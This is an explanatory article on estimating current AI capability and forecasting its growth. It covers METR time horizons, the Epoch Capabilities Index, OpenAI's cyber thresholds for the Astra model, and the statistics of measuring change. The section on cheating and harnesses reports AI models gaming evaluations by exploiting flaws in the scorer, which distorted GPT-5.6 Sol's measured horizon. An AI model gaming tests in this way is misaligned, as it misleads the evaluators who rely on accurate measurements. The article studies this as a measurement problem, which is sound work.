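# Estimating where an AI system stands and forecasting how it will change

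## What is the difference between estimating standing and forecasting change?

Any forecast of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do combines an estimate of what AI systems can do now with a prediction of how much that will change. People can test current systems, but the prediction is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Developers need both the estimate and the prediction because they have to choose safeguards for the model they are about to release and start work on safeguards for later ones. Whether the two call for different methods is less obvious and depends a good deal on what counts as a different method.

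OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced both questions in cybersecurity within one year. It rates its models under internal rules called the Preparedness Framework, which has two danger levels. A capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company expected later models to continue this trend, so it planned as though each new one could reach the level it calls High. In cybersecurity, a model at that level can build working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give real help with stealthy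 intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not show whether its successors would reach that level. OpenAI had to wait to find out, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

The question of where a model stands now came up in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did so well in early evaluations that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

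So OpenAI ran more tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, 25 days after the first notice, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

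It is easier to show that a model has a capability now than to show that it lacks one. One working attack proves that a model can build such an attack, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave the model the wrong tools or too little time. *Path to Astra* is therefore better supported than OpenAI's conclusion that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High but fell short of Critical. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, and that they cannot reliably forecast the capabilities of future models.

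The December statement is hard to judge right or wrong even in hindsight, because the expectation behind it included no date or number. Planning as though each new model could reach High is a precaution, and it would have been sensible even if no model had reached that level for years.

### Standing, change and the sum that joins them

Standing, or level, is what a system, or the best available systems, can do at a stated date. Change is the difference in standing between two dates, past or future. A nowcast estimates the present value of something that nobody has fully measured yet. The word is common in economics, where official figures arrive late and are later revised. A forecast estimates a value at a future date. In *Forecasting and Nowcasting Macroeconomic Variables*, Castle, Hendry and Kitov (2013) say a major difference between the two is that a nowcast can use data about the present,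 such as surveys. Astra's test results were data of this kind. OpenAI had no such data for the models that would follow GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only the record of earlier models.

One line of arithmetic connects these terms:

future standing = present standing + change

If S(t) is a system's standing at time t and h is the length of time ahead, then S(t + h) = S(t) + [S(t + h) − S(t)]. This identity holds for any values, so it gives no reason by itself to prefer any method. It becomes useful when a forecaster replaces the true values with estimates. The forecast is then the estimate of current standing (the nowcast) plus the predicted change, and each can have its own error.

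The sum also needs a scale on which adding makes sense, and common measures of AI differ in this respect.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose by 49 points in three months to reach 76%, so they cannot rise by that much again. As scores approach the limit, the benchmark saturates, which means that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

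The 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, has no ceiling in principle. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates it by measuring task length as the time a human expert takes, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds four times in five. Horizons usually grow by multiplication. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, and says that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, 110 minutes becomes 440 minutes after fourteen months. On a logarithmic scale, the two doublings are equal steps, so the change can be added to the starting value.

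A horizon describes a system's ability at a particular kind of work, not its ability in general. When METR applied its method outside software, it found broadly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight (METR, 2026). A statement of where a system stands therefore needs to name the tasks as well as the date.

A capability index is meant to cover many kinds of task with one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and a model earns a higher value by doing better on harder ones. Epoch AI warns that an ECI value is meaningful only when compared with other models' values. The scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. This makes it convenient to add a forecast change to a model's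 current score, but the score doesn't show which tasks the model can do.

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, estimate GPT-5's score at 2.65 in the method's original units and the growth of the best models at 0.55 units a year. Adding three years of growth to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, while their own extrapolation for October 2028 is about 4.4. A small gap like this can arise because a line fitted to many models need not pass through the latest model's score. Even a forecast this simple requires deciding whether "present standing" means the last measurement or the trend line's value on the same day.

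### One model, or the succession of models

"Change" can refer to a single model or to the best models of each period, and the causes are different.

A given version of a model stays the same after training ends, but its measured performance can still change. Testers may put more effort into elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and computing budget that brings out what a system can do. They may also change the harness (or scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI's finding on Astra is conditional on such factors, stating that the model reaches the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access". The ExploitBench charts in *Path to Astra* show the model under Daybreak Blue, a special access programme for cyber defenders, rather than in the default configuration that ordinary customers receive.

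The set-up can also differ between models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR runs most models in one standard scaffold but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. Ho and colleagues combine their own organisation's consistent tests with outside results that generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Part of an apparent gain between two models may therefore come from the software around them.

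Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, and in June somebody finds a better prompt that raises its score. If the prompt would have worked just as well in January, the model's standing has not changed, and the January estimate was too low. If the gain depends on a new tool that nobody had in January, the model is the same, but the system made up of model and tool can do more. Records of test scores rarely separate these cases, and a cautious assessor has reason to allow for both. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It includes in risk assessment the other software that a developer can reasonably foresee a model being built into, and the computing resources available while the model runs.

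Most forecasts are instead about the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date. Ho and colleagues trace it through the models that were the best available when they were released. The frontier moves when a new model replaces the previous best. The 49 points between August and November 2025 are the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and neither model had to improve after its release to produce that difference. How fast the frontier moves depends on new training runs, new research and the funding for both, none of which a developer can test by rerunning today's model.

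The frontier also depends on whether unreleased systems count. On August 7, 2026, Astra was available inside OpenAI but not to the public, and OpenAI then delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore differ by months if one is forecasting the best system in any laboratory and the other the best system on sale.

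### Three things that "separate methods" can mean

The advice to treat standing and change separately combines at least three proposals, which concern the report, the method and the score.

One proposal is only to report the two estimates separately. A forecaster would state what systems can do now and how much they are expected to change. The code of practice comes close to this. Its signatories evaluate their models throughout development and carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. For each major risk divided into tiers, they also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. The nowcast determines which tier the forecast is about, so a company that places its present model one tier too low will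 estimate the arrival of a tier that it has already reached.

A stronger proposal is to estimate standing and change from different data or different models. Tessier and Armstrong (2015) studied this approach on sales in the American hotel trade in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*. They say the advantage of decomposition is that a forecaster can choose the method and data that suit each part. For AI, that might mean testing current systems intensively to estimate standing, and studying computing budgets and research trends to forecast change.

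Estimating standing and forecasting change can be more or less separate. Ho and colleagues first estimate every model's capability from benchmark scores, without using dates or computing power, and then fit a line through the best models over time. The two steps use different statistical models but depend on the same scores, so a fault in the scores can affect both the starting level and the slope.

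The remaining proposal is to score the accuracy of the two estimates separately after the fact. Suppose a forecaster puts today's time horizon at two hours when it is really four, and expects two doublings over a year in which only one occurs. The forecast and the result are both eight hours. Anyone who checks only the total will credit the forecaster with skill, although both estimates were wrong and the errors may not cancel out next time. Separate scoring would expose this, but it takes more work because someone has to go back and establish what systems could really do on the starting date.

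A person may accept one of these proposals and reject another. A statistician may fit a single curve to dated scores, read both the present value and the growth rate off it, and still report the two figures separately. The organiser of a forecasting tournament may put both questions to the same experts, who answer from the same general knowledge, and score each answer on its own. A government that needs one date for planning may want different methods used for the two questions but a single figure in the report. Evidence for one proposal is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that tests of present models do not reliably forecast later ones. This is a reason to use other evidence when predicting change, but it does not settle how to report or score the result.

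### Three kinds of forecast

Predictions of AI capability come mainly in three kinds, which treat present standing differently. Trend extrapolation extends a curve fitted to past values of one measure, such as the time horizon, so present standing is usually just the latest part of the curve. A benchmark-based forecast predicts performance on one set of tasks from results on others, or from the resources used in training, and may concern an existing model that nobody has yet tested on those tasks. Expert judgement draws on whatever a person knows, and an expert who gives only the year in which AI will pass some milestone may not say how far the best systems are from it today.

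## How is an AI system's current standing estimated?

Evaluators observe passes, failures and percentage scores, and they need a statistical model to infer an AI system's capabilities from them. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every benchmark score is therefore an inference, and that most evaluators do not state the theory of capability behind it. For instance, an evaluator who reports a plain average treats every question as equally informative and every mistake as random noise.

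METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index do more than average scores. Both draw on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on the time people need for a task, while Epoch AI infers it from the AI models' scores.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

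Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person only seconds. Another 157 come from the HCAST collection and take between about a minute and 30 hours, and five are long research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

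METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to complete it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those. The paper also refits METR's data with a more flexible curve.

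An AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In a note of March 2026, METR sets out the curve that it fits to each model's results:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each AI model, the fit estimates the horizon h and β, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

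The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success probability of 80% requires (t/h)^β to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and, for illustration, a β of 0.6. Then 1/β is about 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.1, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With a β of 1 it would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and β, so it isn't an independent measurement. As a result, METR warned in a note of January 2026, a model's improvement on very hard tasks can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

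Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance of completing a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length predicts success on average, but other properties of the tasks also matter a great deal.

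### From benchmark scores to a capability index

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, use benchmark scores without data on how long tasks take humans. They have 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing. The method can still compare an old model and a new one with no benchmark in common, through other models that share benchmarks with each. To keep enough of these links, they exclude any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

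They then fit this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and α is large. The fitting procedure adjusts every C, D and α together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

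The zero and unit of this scale have to be chosen, because the scores don't determine them. Only the difference C − D enters the equation, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 then implies a WinoGrande score of σ(1.60), or about 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 implies about 93%. The published ECI uses another scale, on which GPT-5 has the value 150. Changing the anchor changes the models' capability values but not their ranking.

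Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on C account on average for 81% of the variation between models. The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images. Coding scores are therefore a better guide than C to where a model stands in coding.

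METR's fit, like Epoch's, does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates matter only when someone plots the estimated horizons on a chart. METR fits each AI model separately, so adding a new model does not change the horizons of older ones. But Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new scores can shift the estimates for models that nobody has retested.

### How far a horizon moves with the analysis

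METR's March 2026 note examines how much the measured horizons change when the analyst makes different but reasonable choices. Most of its examples concern Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, at about 12 hours.

The sample of tasks contributes most to the uncertainty in the estimate. METR measures its effect with a bootstrap, which draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary. The resulting interval often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's January note gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author, who also worked on the original study, says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities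 (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The choice of curve can change the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 1.5 times and its 80% horizon by about two times. Much of this difference comes from very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a few seconds, but AI models occasionally fail such tasks. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its record was then strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. When METR tested its curves on task families held back from the fit,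 the curve that predicted best used a single slope β for all models instead of a separate one for each.

METR has published about 15% of the tasks, so models may have been trained on them. For most models, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the gain is real and that it shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

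The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise especially distorts the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high by chance. A model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction is very uncertain, but it lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about a third.

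| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR also found a mistake in its own method. Until March 3, 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common statistical technique called regularization, strongly enough to distort the results. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

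Nearly all these changes lower the most capable model's horizon, so 12 hours may be an overestimate. The lowest figure in the table is still just inside the published interval.

The bootstrap cannot detect errors that affect all the human times in the same direction. METR ignores failed human attempts when it works out how long a task takes. In its January note, METR says that counting a failure after some number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer would raise the measured lengths. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis is one person's work, with code written almost entirely by AI, but it uses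 METR's data. Its main correction goes in the opposite direction from METR's own, so the direction of the overall error is less clear than it appears from the table alone.

### Where the tasks run out

No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to one half.

The evidence is weaker at long task lengths. If two models both have a β of 0.6 but have horizons of 12 and 24 hours, the formula gives them success rates of about 37% and 47% on a 30-hour task. A handful of tasks can't reliably show that difference of ten percentage points. METR has many more tasks to average over at shorter lengths. Cotra adds that the long tasks more often have estimated human times instead of measured ones.

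METR reached this limit in the spring of 2026, when it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. When METR added an early version of the model to its public chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A lower bound may be enough to judge whether a model has passed some danger level, but it is much less useful to a forecaster who needs a starting value, since the true figure could be 17 hours or several times that.

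Epoch can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, so its scale has no fixed upper limit, but it is less precise at the top. Most models score close to zero on a new and very hard benchmark, and it is difficult to estimate how hard a benchmark is from scores that low. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

METR has since extended its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an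 MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, which would put it well beyond the old 16-hour limit. However, this figure is second-hand and has no interval, and METR can seldom time many people on tasks of that length.

### Cheating and harnesses

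Before METR fits a curve, it has to decide what counts as a success, because AI models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task. METR searches for such attempts automatically, and several people then review the suspicious ones. For most models, how METR counts these attempts makes little difference to the horizon, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it changed the result completely.

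METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, under its usual rule of marking cheating as failure. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

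Each rule measures something slightly different. A model that cheats may still be able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate what the model could do if it tried. Counting it as a success measures the model's ability to satisfy a scorer. METR didn't trust any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it judged what the model could do from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and from the long-term trend. The fit uses no release dates, but this judgement relied partly on them through the trend.

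The harness can matter as much as the treatment of cheating. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from the same day, September 3, on a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve in full. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps in view during a long session.

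The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with a competitor, and ARC Prize treats it that way. To judge what a skilled user can do with Astra, 99.9% is more relevant. A forecaster can start from either figure but has to use the same kind of harness for later measurements, because better software could otherwise be mistaken for a better model.

Jo and Wilson explain why more testing does not remove this kind of error. They write an observed score as the sum of the true ability, random noise, and shifts caused by the question's wording, the settings, and the surrounding context. Asking more questions averages out the noise but not the shifts, because every question runs under the same settings. To measure a shift, an evaluator has to vary the set-up.

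Before running the main tasks in an evaluation, METR tries out the new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. This brings each model closer to its best performance but makes the test less uniform. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Even a precise time horizon would measure only how a model performs on METR's tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are so artificial, and the human timing data so poor, that we can learn almost nothing about real capability from the resulting figures.

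Part of the argument comes from METR's own description of its original suite. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share the complications of real work. No model it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure no longer describes the frontier, but the gap between clean and messy tasks is still a reason for caution.

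Witkin's remaining objections concern the people who supplied the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original HCAST tasks had only about three successful attempts each. These recruits were paid by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed, so most of them earned more by working slowly. They also lacked background knowledge. When METR compared contractors like these with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If a task takes a contractor five hours and a specialist one hour, a "five-hour horizon" exaggerates how much of the specialist's work an AI model can replace.

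METR concedes much of this. On its chart page, it says that the human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. The January note lists further problems. Benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which may bias the selection. Any task that a computer can score can also be used to train AI models, so models may be better at such tasks than at work in general. Time isn't always a good measure of difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that its models' success rates did not correlate with a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours the job takes.

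Witkin's objections are strongest against reading a horizon literally, as hours of a typical professional's work. But his conclusion that the benchmark supports no meaningful inference goes too far. Every AI model faces the same tasks with the same recorded human times, so a model that passes many more of the long ones is better at this kind of work, even if each "hour" should be twenty minutes. His complaint about leaked solutions also looks less serious now. He estimates that almost two-thirds of the original HCAST tasks carried some risk of contamination, but when METR later removed the tasks it had published, most models' 50% horizons barely changed.

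Newer tests outside the standard suites support the narrower point that a model can lead every index and still fall short of an ordinary colleague at real work. In METR's November 2026 update, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own employees' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These are small, particular samples of work, and each organisation judged by its own standards.

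In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar case from OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. He argues that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than those people extrapolate from METR's chart using ECI scores. He compares an extrapolated benchmark figure with a measured workplace figure, so part of the difference may come from the extrapolation rather than the benchmark.

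### Research papers that test older models

METR's chart does not cover every leading model. A copy from September 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon, and METR asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. For fields such as medicine, law and education, forecasters often have to rely instead on academic papers, which tend to describe older or weaker models.

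In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available ones. They searched a database of scholarly work and found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested model's ECI score with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

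The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers do not state when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that do state the date and whose models have an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the median for all papers could well be higher, by an amount that depends on the estimated dates.

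Publication delay is only part of the explanation. Some researchers test a smaller, cheaper version of a model when the larger version is already available, such as GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. Others run a capable model with few of the tools or settings that would help it, and many do not report which settings they used. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, report whether the reasoning feature was on.

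About half of the abstracts still state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so they cannot tell how many of those conclusions would change with a better model. A forecaster who reads "AI cannot do this" in such an abstract and treats it as the present level may be relying on a model that was already behind when the researchers tested it. Only 18.4% of the full papers give the date needed to work out how far behind the model was.

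## Can change be measured by comparing two estimates of standing?

The simplest way to measure past change is to subtract an earlier estimate of standing from a later one. Both estimates contain errors, but if they share most of their error, the difference can be more certain than either estimate.

Suppose an evaluator estimates two models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Each estimate has a standard error of s, which means that a 95% interval extends about 1.96s in each direction. The two errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the difference is s² + s² − 2rs², so:

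standard error of the change = s√(2(1 − r))

METR (2026) reports that the intervals reflecting its choice of tasks often extend a factor of two in both directions. A factor of two is one doubling, so 1.96s = 1 and the standard error s is about 0.51 doublings. The table uses this value to compare two models whose measured horizons differ by a factor of four.

| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the change | 95% interval for the fourfold gain |
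|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 doublings | 1.5 to 10.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.51 doublings | 2 to 8 times |
| 0.8 | 0.32 doublings | 2.6 to 6.2 times |

If the errors in two estimates of standing are unrelated, the estimated change is less certain than either estimate. The change is more certain than either estimate when the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, because subtraction cancels the error they share.

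METR does not publish this correlation. It runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so anyone who combines two published intervals in the usual way treats the errors as unrelated. An evaluator could estimate the gap between two models' horizons better by drawing the same random sample of tasks for both models each time and recording the gap. In its January note, METR says only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller". If that means smaller than the bars for one model, the correlation is probably not far above 0.5. Small leads are weak evidence of a real difference even if the correlation is higher. A model whose horizon is 10% longer than the previous record is ahead by 0.14 doublings, less than half the standard error of the gap even at a correlation of 0.8.

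### Which errors cancel

An error cancels completely only if it multiplies both horizons by the same factor. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Every horizon would be longer, but the ratio between any two would stay roughly the same. The same applies to the complaint that METR's contractors work more slowly than experts, if they are slower by a similar factor on short and long tasks.

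Other errors affect weak and strong models differently, and subtracting one estimate from the other can leave these errors in full or even add them together. The penalty that METR removed from its fit in March 2026 had tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, exaggerating the change between them. Noise in the human times has a similar effect. METR's correction for this noise lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.65 doublings but barely changes the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. If that correction is right, an uncorrected comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and a much older model overstates the change by almost 0.65 doublings.

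Such errors matter less over long periods. METR's January note says the trend changes little whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Those figures differ by 2.6 doublings, but the increase from one second to 12 hours is more than 15 doublings.

### An older dispute about gain scores

Psychologists and educational researchers argued for decades about a similar comparison, subtracting a person's first test score from their second to measure change. In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) examined the methods then in use for estimating individual change and recommended procedures for research and personnel decisions that don't require such estimates.

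The objection to change scores concerns their reliability. A score's reliability is the share of its variation between people that comes from true differences rather than error. For two tests with equal spread and unrelated errors, the standard formula is:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the tests − correlation of the scores) / (1 − correlation of the scores)

Take two good tests, each with a reliability of 0.9, whose scores correlate at 0.8. The difference then has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or only 0.5. To see why, set the variance of each test to 1. Error makes up 0.1 of each, so the difference contains 0.2 of error variance. The total variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so half of it is error. People who did well on one test mostly did well on the other, so the subtraction removes most of the true differences between them and none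 of the error. (The 0.8 here is a correlation between people's scores. The r in the earlier formula is a correlation between errors, and has the opposite effect.)

David Rogosa and John Willett replied in the 1980s that low reliability does not make the difference a bad measure of change, because it may only mean that everyone changed by a similar amount. If some people improve a lot and others hardly at all, their scores on the two tests correlate less. With a correlation of 0.4, the difference between scores on the same tests has a reliability of 0.83. Williams and Zimmerman (1996) also argue that the case against gain scores depends on misleading assumptions about the values used in the formula.

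An average gain can be measured precisely even when the reliability of individual gains is zero. Suppose 100 pupils each improve by exactly 10 points, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. The reliability of their gains is zero because their true gains are all the same. But the average gain has a standard error of only 2√2/√100, or 0.28 points, so the pupils clearly improved. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) accepts that this can happen but warns against exaggerating its importance, since the reliability of the two original tests still affects how easily researchers can detect a change.

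For AI, Cronbach and Furby's caution applies when someone asks which developer improved most over the past year. Leading developers' models stay close together. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other when the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year. The developers' true gains probably differ by little, so measurement error could easily determine the ranking. Rogosa and Willett's reply applies when someone asks how far the frontier has moved. For that question, the error must be small compared with the total change, whether or not developers' gains differ.

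*The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* argues that people who study change are mainly interested in its rate. The rate is the change divided by the time between the two measurements, so the error is divided by that time too. If the two errors are unrelated, the table's error of 0.72 doublings becomes 2.9 doublings a year for models released three months apart, but only 0.24 for models released three years apart. For comparison, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by 3 doublings a year. Comparing two successive releases therefore gives almost no information about the rate, while a comparison across three years can measure it fairly well.

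### Equal steps and equal gains

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published evidence that a doubling represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale, whereas this arithmetic counts every doubling as the same amount.

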